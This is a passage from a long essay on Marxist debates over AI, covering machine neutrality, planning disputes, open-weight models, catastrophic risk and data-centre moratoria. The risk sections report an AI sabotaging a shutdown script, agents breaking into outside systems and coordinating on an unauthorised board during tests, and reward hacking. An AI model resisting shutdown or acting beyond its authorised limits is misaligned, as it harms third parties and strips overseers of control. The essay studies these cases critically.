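Saito's account of the "productive forces of capital" gives a general reason to doubt that machines are neutral, but it doesn't prove that any particular machine can serve only capitalists.

The historian David Noble found stronger evidence in the machine-tool industry. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate metal cutting. In one, a machinist made the first part by hand, and the machine recorded the movements and repeated them. In the other, a programmer in an office wrote the instructions. Noble argued that the Air Force and large manufacturers preferred office programming partly because it moved knowledge from the shop floor to management.

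But Noble also described an arms factory at Kongsberg in Norway, where a strong union had won machinists the right to edit the programs themselves. The design made it easier for managers to take control but didn't guarantee that they would.

Socialists have also made one large attempt to take over a capitalist system of management, that of the American engineer Frederick Taylor. Under Taylor's system, managers collected workers' knowledge and returned it to them as detailed written instructions. Lenin called this enslavement before the revolution, but in 1918 he urged Soviet Russia to adopt whatever was scientific in it. Soviet managers went on to set output norms and pay piece rates, much as capitalist managers did. This suggests that new owners may not be enough to change how work is managed, although poverty, civil war and dictatorship would probably have made Soviet factories harsh under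 any system.

### Gorz's open and locking technologies

André Gorz's distinction between open and locking technologies, which Saito uses, can be used to sort technologies one by one. The test is whether a technology widens or narrows people's freedom to direct their own activity. Gorz adapted the distinction from Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society (Larrère, *L'écologie politique d'André Gorz*, 2017). According to the website Resilience, Gorz opposed French nuclear power in the 1970s mainly for political reasons, because it involved centralised and authoritarian control.

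Under Gorz's test, a nuclear reactor is a lock mostly because of physics, since someone has to guard the fuel and the waste whoever owns the plant. Users of a commercial chatbot are locked in mostly because the company runs it on its own servers and can raise the price, change how the chatbot behaves or close their accounts. New owners could remove much of this dependence by letting people download and alter the model, but some would remain because even specialists can explain only a small part of what happens inside a large model. The same model can therefore get different results on Gorz's test, depending on how people get access to it.

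Olivier Fressard, writing in the same booklet as Larrère, says that Gorz accepted large-scale industry as a source of cheap standard goods but wanted to keep it within narrow limits. People would then have time for work they chose themselves, using sophisticated tools in local workshops. A society that followed Gorz might keep some data centres on similar terms.

### Pasquinelli on the division of labour

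Matteo Pasquinelli looks for capitalism's influence deeper in the design. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), he argues that engineers design machines mainly by imitating the way managers have already divided up the work. His Deutscher Memorial Prize lecture, *Vectors for Workers* (2025), restates this theory and adds others.

Pasquinelli's main historical case is the calculation of mathematical tables. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised this work like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of less trained people only added and subtracted. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 show how this was possible. They differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences grow by 2 each time, so somebody who can only add can work out that the next difference is 9 and the next square is 25. Once the job consisted entirely of simple steps, Charles Babbage could design a machine,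 the Difference Engine, to do them. Pasquinelli concludes that computing began as the automation of divided mental labour.

Babbage also noticed that an employer who divides a job can buy exactly the skill each step needs, instead of paying an expert to do everything. So the division of labour is also a way to measure workers and rank them by pay. Pasquinelli finds the same pattern in AI. Researchers built ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures important for image recognition, with the help of online workers who did tiny repetitive tasks. Frank Rosenblatt, who developed an early neural network in the 1950s, borrowed statistical techniques from psychometrics, the field that produced the IQ test.

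This is a good reason to doubt that the clinic's program is neutral. It relies on a figure of two hours per home visit, so somebody must have timed the nurses and decided to treat all visits as equal. A new owner who changed only the objective would keep those timings and the view of nursing behind them.

Pasquinelli's argument is weaker when he writes that "all knowledge is a division of labour at large". If that were true, AI would copy the division of labour in any society, and we would learn little about capitalism from the theory. Language models also fit his theory less well than ImageNet does, because they learn mostly from finished texts, which seldom record how people divided the work of producing them.

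Pasquinelli says that under a different mode of production, machines could embody different social relations, and that fair pay, useful goods and lower resource use could guide automation. His theory supports redesigning AI more than rejecting it.

### Morozov and Benanav

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks most socialists have not faced this problem. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he complains that they treat technology as a "neutral kit" that they can put into better institutions later. He sees capitalist choices throughout a large language model. Companies train it on text they collected cheaply, tune it to sound plausible and charge by use. They also make it converse like a person, which encourages users to become attached to it.

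Morozov's main target is Aaron Benanav, who teaches at Cornell University and has designed what he calls a multi-criterial economy. Benanav wants a society to pursue several aims, such as sustainability, good work, care and free time, without reducing them to one number. Capitalist firms, by contrast, pursue profit, and Soviet planners pursued output. In Benanav's economy, people would receive credits to spend on consumption. Firms would trade in points that they could not pay out as personal income or save for investment. Investment Boards with elected representatives would decide which large projects to fund, and a public database called the Data Matrix would help people compare the likely results.

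Morozov objects that this economy applies values to technology from outside, while AI changes the people who hold them. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of daily life, and users are still finding out what this means for teaching or friendship. A board could require AI to be fair, private and energy-efficient, and people might still feel that others had designed it without consulting them. He wants cities, co-operatives and movements to try out their own systems, such as a model that lets teachers and pupils work in their own dialect, and to abandon those that fail.

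Benanav answered in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, where he denies treating technology as neutral and writes that technologies "are not mere tools". The Nation's podcast *A New Economy Will Deliver Better Technology* (2025) is also about his vision of how a new economy would change the technology a society creates.

Benanav's main reply is that resources are scarce, so somebody has to choose between projects. In his economy, a school could try existing AI tools on its ordinary budget without asking a board. But if a district wanted its own system for 20 to 30 million points, and the whole education sector had 100 million to invest that year, other projects would lose out. Benanav agrees that people's values change as they act, but says this is equally true when they have a child or move to another country. The boards would therefore choose between rival projects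 instead of settling a list of values beforehand, and the Data Matrix would have no power to decide.

This is a good answer because Morozov's city and co-operative models would also need chips and electricity, and he does not say who should get them first. Benanav is less convincing about AI itself. He says that AI agents "are repeatedly announced but remain undelivered", although programmers already use them widely. He also says that AI lacks the rapid cost declines of solar power, but this is hard to reconcile with the IEA's figures, which show that each AI task needs less and less energy.

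Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, replies that he never opposed large-scale public funding. He now directs his criticism at the firm. Benanav's firms would face receivership if they could not keep to their budgets, so Morozov thinks they would value care only in a form that fits the accounts. If a nurse sits with a dying patient for an hour, for example, the accounts show mainly a cost. But a society without such accounts would still have a limited number of nurses, and Morozov proposes no other way to decide where they should work. He admits that he has offered a "mood board" rather than the blueprints Benanav wants.

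Neither productivist nor ecosocialist Marxists believe that socialists could take over AI unchanged. They disagree mainly about how a socialist society should choose what to build next, and that disagreement leaves open how much of today's AI it could keep.

### What new owners could change

Chips are probably the most neutral part of an AI system. They multiply large tables of numbers, and similar processors run video games, weather forecasts and chatbots. New owners could decide who gets computing time, schedule heavy work for when solar power is plentiful, and limit total computing. But they would inherit data centres built where it suited the companies, along with their demand for electricity and water. Because of that demand, Tanuro says common ownership is not enough. The new owners would also depend on foreign suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the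 most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. If a government seized its data centres and then lost access to these suppliers, its equipment would be out of date within a few years.

New owners could ask for consent to use training data, pay writers and include neglected languages. This would help future models more than existing ones, because a model does not store each text in a separate place from which it could be deleted. The only sure way to remove a text's influence is to retrain the model without it. Some of the bias also comes from the material available. Close to half the pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers start from, are in English. A public owner who wanted equal coverage of languages would have to pay people to write or record much of what is missing.

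Developers train a typical chatbot in two main stages. They first train the model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. This objective doesn't involve profit, and a socialist laboratory could use it unchanged. In the second stage, people compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer.

The owner's purposes shape the model mainly at this later stage. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much and withdrew it within days, partly blaming a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Morozov could cite this as proof that a company's wish to please its customers shapes the system. But the quick reversal suggests that this part of the design is relatively easy to alter. A public service that trained its chatbot on citizens' ratings could make the same mistake.

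Model weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. New owners could copy them almost for free and train them further, but they would inherit tendencies they could not see. Those hidden tendencies also affect whether anyone could be sure of keeping control.

The way AI is used is the easiest part to change. A delivery platform could keep its route-finding software and give couriers more time. But if firms have dismissed their translators and nobody has trained new ones, a change of ownership will not bring the skill back. Morozov's objection is strongest here, because the citizens deciding how to use AI would have formed many of their habits while using the companies' versions.

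### Open-weight models as a test

Some developers publish their models' weights so other people can run and alter them. This allows a limited test of a takeover, since the new user gets the model without the company. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence with very few restrictions. R1 refused to answer many questions that are sensitive for the Chinese government, or answered them with the official line. A month later, the American company Perplexity published a version it had trained further on about 40,000 prompts to answer such questions. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned as well as before.

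A new user could thus change a model's politics quickly without building a new one. In 2025, however, Can Rager and colleagues found that a smaller model from Perplexity's series gave some of the old refusals again after it was compressed to save memory. The retraining had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without removing all of it. Both companies are also private, so the test shows what happens when a model gets a new purpose but provides little evidence about a new kind of economy.

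On Gorz's test, R1 is only partly open. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders can't fully check how it made the model or reproduce it exactly. The full version needs roughly 700 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, although smaller versions run on a laptop. Users also depend on DeepSeek, or on another developer with many chips, to make the next model.

Public institutions in Switzerland went further with Apertus, a language model they released in September 2025. They published its weights and training methods and documented its training data. They left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it. The data covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not in English. Apertus was less capable than the best commercial models, but its developers had avoided several of the choices that Morozov calls capitalist.

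They still used Nvidia's chips, the same basic architecture as commercial models, and next-word prediction. Public owners can therefore change the data and the terms of access without waiting for a different kind of AI. But a publicly funded model in a capitalist country can't show whether a socialist society would eventually develop one, as Pasquinelli's theory suggests it might.

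## What each view implies about catastrophic AI risk

Perplexity changed most of R1's answers on Chinese politics, but some of the old refusals later came back in a smaller model. A socialist government that took over a more dangerous system would have the same difficulty being sure what it had removed. Marxists have written much less about catastrophic risk than about jobs or electricity, and those who write about it disagree about whether AI could threaten human survival.

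### Tanuro on superintelligence

In thesis 14 of his text on Links, Tanuro says AI is dangerous because it is the "hostile force" par excellence, not because machines might become "superintelligent". "Hostile force" is Marx's phrase for the machine that confronts the worker, and Tanuro argues that making AI more powerful gives more power to what already dominates us. He describes a different danger in thesis 25, where he says a more powerful AI that inserted itself into many systems could cut off basic services, produce dangerous viruses or trigger a nuclear attack, "without anyone knowing exactly how".

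The two theses are more compatible than they look. Tanuro's definition of intelligence rules out a superintelligent machine, but a virus can kill millions without being intelligent. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI mostly use "superintelligence" for a system that is much better than people at achieving goals, regardless of how it works internally. Tanuro rejects the word, but an AI that spreads through other people's systems by itself is what these researchers fear.

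Tanuro's explanation of the danger in thesis 14 is harder to extend to thesis 25. In thesis 14, capitalists use AI against workers, but a nuclear attack that nobody ordered would benefit no one and would destroy the capitalists' property too. So in thesis 25 he points to competition between companies and states, mainly in China and the United States, which race to build AI with military uses, keep their research secret and abandon the "organised scepticism" of normal science. Competition can explain why people would connect a system they don't understand to a power grid, but not why the system would then do harm.

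He comes closest to explaining that in thesis 22, where he says that AI deceives people, as its makers do, and even "prevents itself from being switched off". Some models have resisted being switched off in tests. In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Palisade suspected that this came from training, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks and may accidentally reward it for getting around obstacles. A workers' co-operative that trained a model this way might get the same result, whatever its members believed.

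Tanuro also argues that these scenarios are not science fiction, because capitalism has failed to stop climate change even though scientists have documented it thoroughly. That failure is a good reason to doubt that governments would prevent an AI disaster they foresaw, but it is not evidence that such a disaster will happen.

### Pröbsting and the 2023 statement

In an article on Links, Pröbsting treats the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI as a "serious warning". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement that May. It gives no mechanism, probability or policy. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

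Pröbsting blames private property for turning productive forces into destructive ones, so it is awkward for his argument that the company heads, who control that property, signed the warning. A sceptic can say they wanted to make their products sound powerful or hoped for regulations that would keep out smaller rivals, but those motives don't explain why Hinton signed, since he had left Google a few weeks earlier so that he could speak freely, or why Bengio did, since he works at a university.

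Pröbsting could reply that executives may see the danger and still carry on, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. This argument would fit his theory well and be better than the one he gives. He calls AI "just another example" of a destructive force, after a list that includes nuclear power stations and genetically modified crops. Neither could plausibly kill everyone, so the comparison does little to support a warning about extinction.

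### Foster and the "metaphysical twins"

Foster is more suspicious of such warnings. In the essay that Janata Weekly reposted, he adopts Crawford's term "enchanted determinism", which means treating AI as magical but its predictions as certain. Crawford describes the utopian version, in which AI solves every problem, and the dystopian version, in which it is the greatest peril, as "metaphysical twins". In her view, both present AI as a brain without a body or a history and distract people from asking whom the systems serve. Villarreal (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, also rejects both utopian and dystopian predictions on Marxist grounds.

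This is fair criticism of stories in which a program suddenly becomes self-aware and takes over the world. But we can't tell how dangerous a technology is by asking whom it serves. Knowing whom a nuclear missile serves, for example, doesn't make it any safer. Many of the people who warn about AI are not determinists either, since they demand that companies stop developing it and so must think companies can stop.

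Foster mainly fears war, surveillance and ecological damage. He reports that the United States used Anthropic's Claude model in the war on Iran that began in February 2026, and that the model produced up to a thousand ranked targets in the first 24 hours. Darko Suvin, a scholar of science fiction, writes in *I Am Afraid of AI*, published by Historical Materialism, that he fears AI will be "a key tool" in killing and injuring people.

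Foster also warns of "ecological, military, and social exterminism". The historian E. P. Thompson coined "exterminism" in a 1980 essay on the nuclear arms race. The essay is probably the closest Marxists have come to a theory of extinction risk, and it gives little support to anyone who blames capitalism alone. Thompson thought the weapons programmes in both the American and Soviet blocs had acquired a momentum of their own, which the usual Marxist analysis of class and imperialism couldn't explain.

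The art historian T. J. Demos is more dismissive. In *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* (2026), he counts AI superintelligence among the "hallucinated villains" that the technology industry's right wing uses to mobilise people. He also criticises effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. He says its billionaire supporters look millions of years ahead and put hypothetical risks before poverty, inequality and climate change.

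That is a reasonable objection to arguments that depend on the distant future, but the case for taking the risk seriously can rest on people alive today. There are about 8 billion of them, so a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, mostly in poor and middle-income countries. Demos would have to show that the chance is far smaller to answer this argument, and he doesn't try to.

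### Lovely's case against the companies

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the left should take the risk of human extinction seriously because of who is building AI. His cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), opens with two influential people who seem unconcerned about machines replacing humans. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), said that "we should not resist succession".

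In Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, which reprints parts of his argument, Lovely writes that an obedient AGI would be the worker capitalists dream of, since it would need no wages and could not join a union. If it could also do AI research, its owners would run as many copies as they could afford, and the copies would help build better systems. Nobody would have to intend any harm, which Lovely illustrates with Stephen Hawking's example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants.

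Lovely's best point is that a dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. By the time an AI was powerful enough to threaten humanity, he argues, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. Tanuro and Pröbsting say in general terms that capitalism makes AI dangerous, but Lovely identifies when ownership would matter most, which is when someone must decide whether to shut the AI down. People whose fortunes depend on an AI will find reasons to leave it running. A government whose army depended on it might do the same, though a democratic government would also have to answer to the people at risk.

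His evidence that the threat exists is weaker. He cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Only about 17 per cent of those contacted replied, and people who know how to build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting what it will do. The survey does show that the worry is common among experts.

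Lovely also doubts that companies will keep their promises. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a This Is Hell! interview about the article, he mentions OpenAI's pledge to give its non-profit all returns above 100 times what investors had put in. He says the public had to take the company's word for it. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Lovely's argument doesn't depend on Marx's theory of history or on ecological limits, so either camp could use it. He says socialists who refuse to think about what future systems could do are "ceding their seat at the table".

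### Chinese Marxists on loss of control

In the article on intelligent society, Wang warns that applying AI by the logic of capital "may pose existential risks to humanity". Wang treats capital as the threat, saying that fear of AI is ultimately fear of its malicious or excessive use. Lan and Chen both quote a passage from *The German Ideology* in which people's own product becomes a power above them and escapes their control, and both blame private property for this. Marx and Engels were writing about the division of labour, which makes a society's combined activity feel like an outside force, but Lan and Chen apply the passage to technology.

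Wang says that people will remain in charge of work as long as AI's labour and human labour are not "equivalent and interchangeable". Wang thinks an AI outdoing people at a task means about as little as a bulldozer winning a weightlifting medal. That is sensible for machines that do one thing well, but AGI, the case that worries people, would not be limited in this way, so Wang's condition might not hold.

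Chen accepts more of the premises behind the worry, including that AI might become a subject of its own and that the human advantage of having a body won't last forever. That advantage matters a great deal to Chen, who argues that people can own things because they have bodies with which to act on the world, and that so far things have not been able to own people. Yet Chen looks forward to "human-machine symbiosis and win-win cooperation" and does not say what would keep the stronger partner cooperative.

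Some other Chinese scholars are much more worried. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who advises the government on AI, told Pekingnology that loss of control was the most concerning of the three main kinds of AI risk. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, regards superintelligence as an existential risk, according to the newsletter ChinAI. One of his conditions for building it safely is unlimited energy, presumably so that people and machines would not have to compete for power. Zhao also wrote, in an endorsement of a book on superintelligence for Fudan University, that every proposed response might fail.

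At a conference reported by Fudan University, Yan Hongxiu, who teaches at a School of Marxism in Shanghai, spoke about "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI aligned once it is far more capable than its makers. So at least one Chinese Marxist treats control as a technical question as well as a question of ownership. Official policy does too to some extent. The Marxism Research Network quotes Xi's call for AI to develop in "beneficial, safe, and fair directions", and China's 2023 governance initiative proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk, which would be largely unnecessary if socialism were enough protection.

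Western productivists have said even less about catastrophic AI risk. Bastani's book lists five crises that capitalism faces, but the one about machines concerns unemployment. Huber writes about power grids, and Case wants the United Nations to control AI but mostly expects it to bring abundance. We therefore have to infer what they should think about extinction from their premises.

### What follows for productivists

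Sutton's "succession" is a problem for anyone who measures progress by the growth of the productive forces, because productive power might continue to grow if machines went on inventing and producing after people had died out. Marx called the human being "the main force of production", but that alone is a weak reason to deny that extinction could be progress, since an AI that did everything better than people would make their labour power unnecessary.

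Cohen's theory offers a better argument. He derived the development thesis from facts about people, who live in scarcity and are clever enough to reduce it. Without people, growth would help nobody and there would be no relations of production to change. Communism was also meant to let human beings develop freely. On the productivists' own terms, then, human extinction would end the history their theory describes rather than be a stage in it.

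The theory also assumes that people can repair the damage afterwards. Stalin held that relations of production catch up with the productive forces "sooner or later", and Cohen also allowed for long periods when the two don't fit. The British cotton industry roughly followed this pattern. Mills used power looms for decades before Parliament limited women and young people to ten hours of work a day in 1847, and by then many handloom weavers had been ruined. But society had survived and could still pass the law. After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct anything, and if people had permanently lost control to machines, the survivors would lack the power to do so.

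Marx and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* that each past class struggle had ended either in the revolutionary reconstitution of society or in "the common ruin of the contending classes". A productivist who takes the second possibility seriously has a reason to accept some delay.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI could start a good future now that would last 1,000 years, but with a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The expected value is 900 good years. Waiting ten years leaves at most 990 good years. The delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 9.1 per cent, a cut of about one percentage point, since 90.9 per cent of 990 is 900.

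The result depends heavily on how far ahead someone looks. Over 100 years, the same ten-year delay would have to remove the entire 10 per cent risk to break even. Over 50 years, even removing the entire risk would not make up for the delay. But the calculation gives the years of waiting no value, which overstates the loss from delay, because people already have lives worth living. Marx wrote in the 1859 Preface that capitalism would bring only the "prehistory" of human society to a close, so a productivist who follows him should look very far ahead.

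Delay reduces the risk only if researchers use the time to learn how to control AI and rival developers also wait.

A productivist can also reply that people in poverty would bear most of the harm. Parents who lose a child during the ten years gain nothing from a better world centuries later. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Lovely quotes, claims that any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls a form of murder. A socialist could make much the same argument without sharing his faith in markets.

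Nearly 5 million children under five die every year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths (another illustrative figure), a ten-year delay would lead to nearly 5 million more deaths. But cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million expected lives among people already alive, so the delay would save as many expected lives as it lost if it reduced the risk by only 0.06 points. Someone who is sure that AI can't cause extinction won't be persuaded by this, but anyone less certain needs a further argument against waiting.

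It would still be unfair to make the poorest people bear the burden of keeping everyone safe. Pröbsting points out that most people suffer from well-known diseases that would be easy to cure if the money were available. If so, existing medicines could already do much of what AI might do for these children, and a government that asked the world to wait for AI could pay for those medicines in the meantime.

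### What follows for ecosocialists

Marx called revolutions the locomotives of history. In notes for his essay *On the Concept of History* (1940), the German critic Walter Benjamin suggested that they might instead be an attempt by the train's passengers, humanity, to pull the "emergency brake". He wrote the essay after the Nazis had defeated the German workers' movement, which he blamed for believing that technical progress was carrying it forward.

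In *One-Way Street* (1928), Benjamin had already warned that all would be lost if workers did not abolish the bourgeoisie before economic and technical development reached a certain point, which he associated with inflation and gas warfare. Ecosocialists have since applied his image of revolution as an emergency brake to growth and climate change. Michael Löwy, who commented on Tanuro's theses, is one of them.

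Benjamin's image of the emergency brake suits dangerous AI well. If the bridge ahead is down, the passengers need to stop the train however much coal it burns. The image also meets the objection to "sooner or later", since people have to pull a brake before the crash. It is less helpful for thinking about rivalry, because each AI power is driving its own train and the passengers on one can't stop the others.

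Ecosocialists' proposed limits on computing would probably slow dangerous AI too, because developers have usually needed more computing to train more capable models. But a limit meant to save energy could miss the most dangerous systems. By common estimates, training GPT-4 used around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about 0.01 per cent of what data centres used in 2024. A government could halve data centres' electricity and still leave enough for a training run a hundred times larger. A company with a fixed ration would also probably give up its free video generator before its most advanced research.

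Efficiency gains weaken such a limit further. If the energy needed for each task kept falling tenfold a year, as the IEA says it has recently, the same ration would allow a thousand times as many tasks after three years. To reduce the danger, a government would have to limit the size of individual training runs or restrict what AI systems may do. Tanuro's preference for specific AIs and O'Neill and colleagues' preference for tools over agents come closer to this than a cap on electricity does. Both would still leave some danger, since someone could use a specialised protein-design program to design a toxin.

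An objection based only on energy use doesn't apply to a system that is efficient but dangerous. World Ecology (2026), for example, uses thermodynamics to dispute the idea that computing power can substitute for natural resources. If the argument is right, it refutes one promise of abundance, but it gives no reason to stop a model that runs on a few solar panels and can shut down a hospital's computers.

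### A dirty system and a clean one

Two imaginary systems show which dangers each view helps people detect and which it doesn't. The first makes video advertisements using electricity from coal, causing 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. It can't act outside its own program, so it poses no catastrophic risk. The second runs entirely on solar power and uses recycled chips. It is an agent that raises a factory's output, but it is also very good at breaking into computer networks and sometimes does so without instructions.

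The verdicts in the table follow from the premises of each view. No author in either camp has discussed these two systems.

| Premises | Dirty but safe | Clean but unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Productivism that counts only output | Keep it if people value what it makes | Keep it |
| Productivism that also counts human survival | Keep it, perhaps with cleaner power | Stop it until people can control it |
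| Ecosocialism that counts only resource use | Stop or shrink it | Keep it |
| Ecosocialism that also counts human survival | Stop or shrink it | Stop it until people can control it |

People who hold either view in its narrowest form would approve of the dangerous system. Both groups can correct this using premises they already accept. Ecosocialists need to change their position less, because they are used to refusing profitable technologies, and Tanuro already names "the survival of the species" as a reason for degrowth. Productivists have to accept that even a machine that works very well may have to be delayed.

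Productivists and ecosocialists disagree much more about the dirty system than about the dangerous one. Huber could call the video advertisements a waste but still argue that the way to cut their emissions is to replace the coal. Tanuro would reply that society doesn't need the advertisements, whatever powers them. This disagreement is about growth and has almost nothing to do with extinction.

### The break-ins of 2026

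Several times in 2026, AI agents acted in ways that resembled Tanuro's thesis 25 on a small scale. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models shared by developers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

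The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show that AI agents can attack real systems without being asked to.

Competition may explain part of this. Companies racing each other have a motive to run large numbers of powerful agents before they know how to contain them. But people in a public laboratory can also set up a test wrongly, and companies can resist competitive pressure. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

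Ownership explains much less about why the agents attacked. Neither company wanted the break-ins, which embarrassed both. The more likely cause is that developers train AI to do well on a measure that never exactly matches what they want. OpenAI met a harmless version of this problem in 2016, when it was still a non-profit. It trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race.

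Soviet planners had the same difficulty without computers. Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible, because planners measured output in tonnes. So socialism doesn't remove the gap between a target and its purpose, and an AI system can exploit that gap much faster than a factory manager.

More capable models may make the problem worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This is only one comparison, but it supports Tanuro's fear of "even more powerful" AI better than it supports his claim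 that the machine simply carries out the logic of capital.

A socialist society could change how much risk it accepts. Public owners wouldn't lose money by waiting, and they could publish their failures so that others learned from them. Soviet history suggests that they might hide them instead. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. The state owned the laboratory, and rivalry with another military power was enough to produce the secrecy that Tanuro blames on capitalist competition.

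Tanuro could answer that this is why he wants to abolish capitalism worldwide and not in one country. The answer is consistent, but it requires revolutions to succeed in every leading AI power before any of them builds a system it can't control. Even then, engineers would still have to learn how to make an AI do what people mean, though without having to beat a rival to it.

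## The dispute over data-centre moratoria and pauses

In 2026 American socialists argued about whether governments should stop companies from building data centres. This would be a much smaller step than revolutions in every leading AI power, which are a distant prospect. The argument only partly followed the division between productivists and ecosocialists. Many participants are not Marxists, and one of the harshest critics of the main bill is an ecosocialist.

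### The federal bill

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, both self-described democratic socialists, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt construction of AI data centres above 20 megawatts, according to the Washington Examiner's opinion piece against the bill, *We've seen the data center hysterics before*. The halt would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that explicitly lifted it. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* lists subjects for that law, including federal oversight of AI systems, jobs lost to automation, union labour on building sites, and protection for household bills and the climate.

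The text that WIBC quotes also covers "upgrading", and the effect of the freeze depends on whether this includes putting new chips into an existing building. If it does, the freeze would become more restrictive every year as old chips wore out. If it doesn't, a company could multiply its computing power without constructing a new building.

Sanders's concerns extended beyond electricity. At the launch he said AI would affect even "our very survival as human beings on this planet" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, agreed with the interior secretary that it would be a "surrender flag" to China. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a moratorium was still not under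 consideration by 1 July, when a House committee was preparing to vote on data-centre energy legislation. A few Republicans have nevertheless called for some kind of federal limit, including Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Nancy Mace, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the idea.

Data centres became a major issue in the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 17 November, some current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass the national moratorium bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If Congress passes it, President Trump, who wants more data centres, could veto it.

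### States and towns

When the environmental group Food & Water Watch first called for a national moratorium in October 2025, people mostly dismissed it "out of hand", one of the group's directors told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By December more than 230 organisations had signed a letter to Congress asking for one, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill calling for nationwide AI data center*.

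In April, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She wrote that she supported a moratorium in general but could not sign this bill (Reader Supported News, *A Look at the Growing Movement to Stop Data Centers*). Days later she suspended her campaign for the US Senate. In *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech*, Taylor and Levin (2026) treat this as a warning to other politicians, though they don't show that the veto ended her campaign.

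By June, New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not said whether she would sign it, according to Spotlight PA (2026). In July she imposed a moratorium by executive order and continued negotiating a broader law. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) calls her order the first statewide moratorium by any governor.

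Local opponents have won some votes against data centres, but developers can often build anyway. Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the campaign by the Tucson branch of the Democratic Socialists of America against Project Blue, whose developer had said it would build only if the city annexed the land and supplied water. The city council refused in August 2025, but the developer switched to air cooling and pressed ahead outside the city. In Saline township, Michigan, officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people, which settled, and the project is now going ahead, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026).

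Local opponents blocked or stalled about 48 projects in 2025, worth an estimated $156 billion, according to Taylor and Levin. That is roughly a fifth of the $710 billion that the largest technology companies are expected to spend on data centres in North America in 2026, according to Al-Gharib's *Struggles intensify against AI data centers*. But some of the stalled projects will go ahead later or elsewhere. In May Goldman Sachs still expected data centres' power demand to double between 2025 and 2027, even though it assumed that about half of announced projects would open late or never.

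### Is a moratorium a "terrible idea"?

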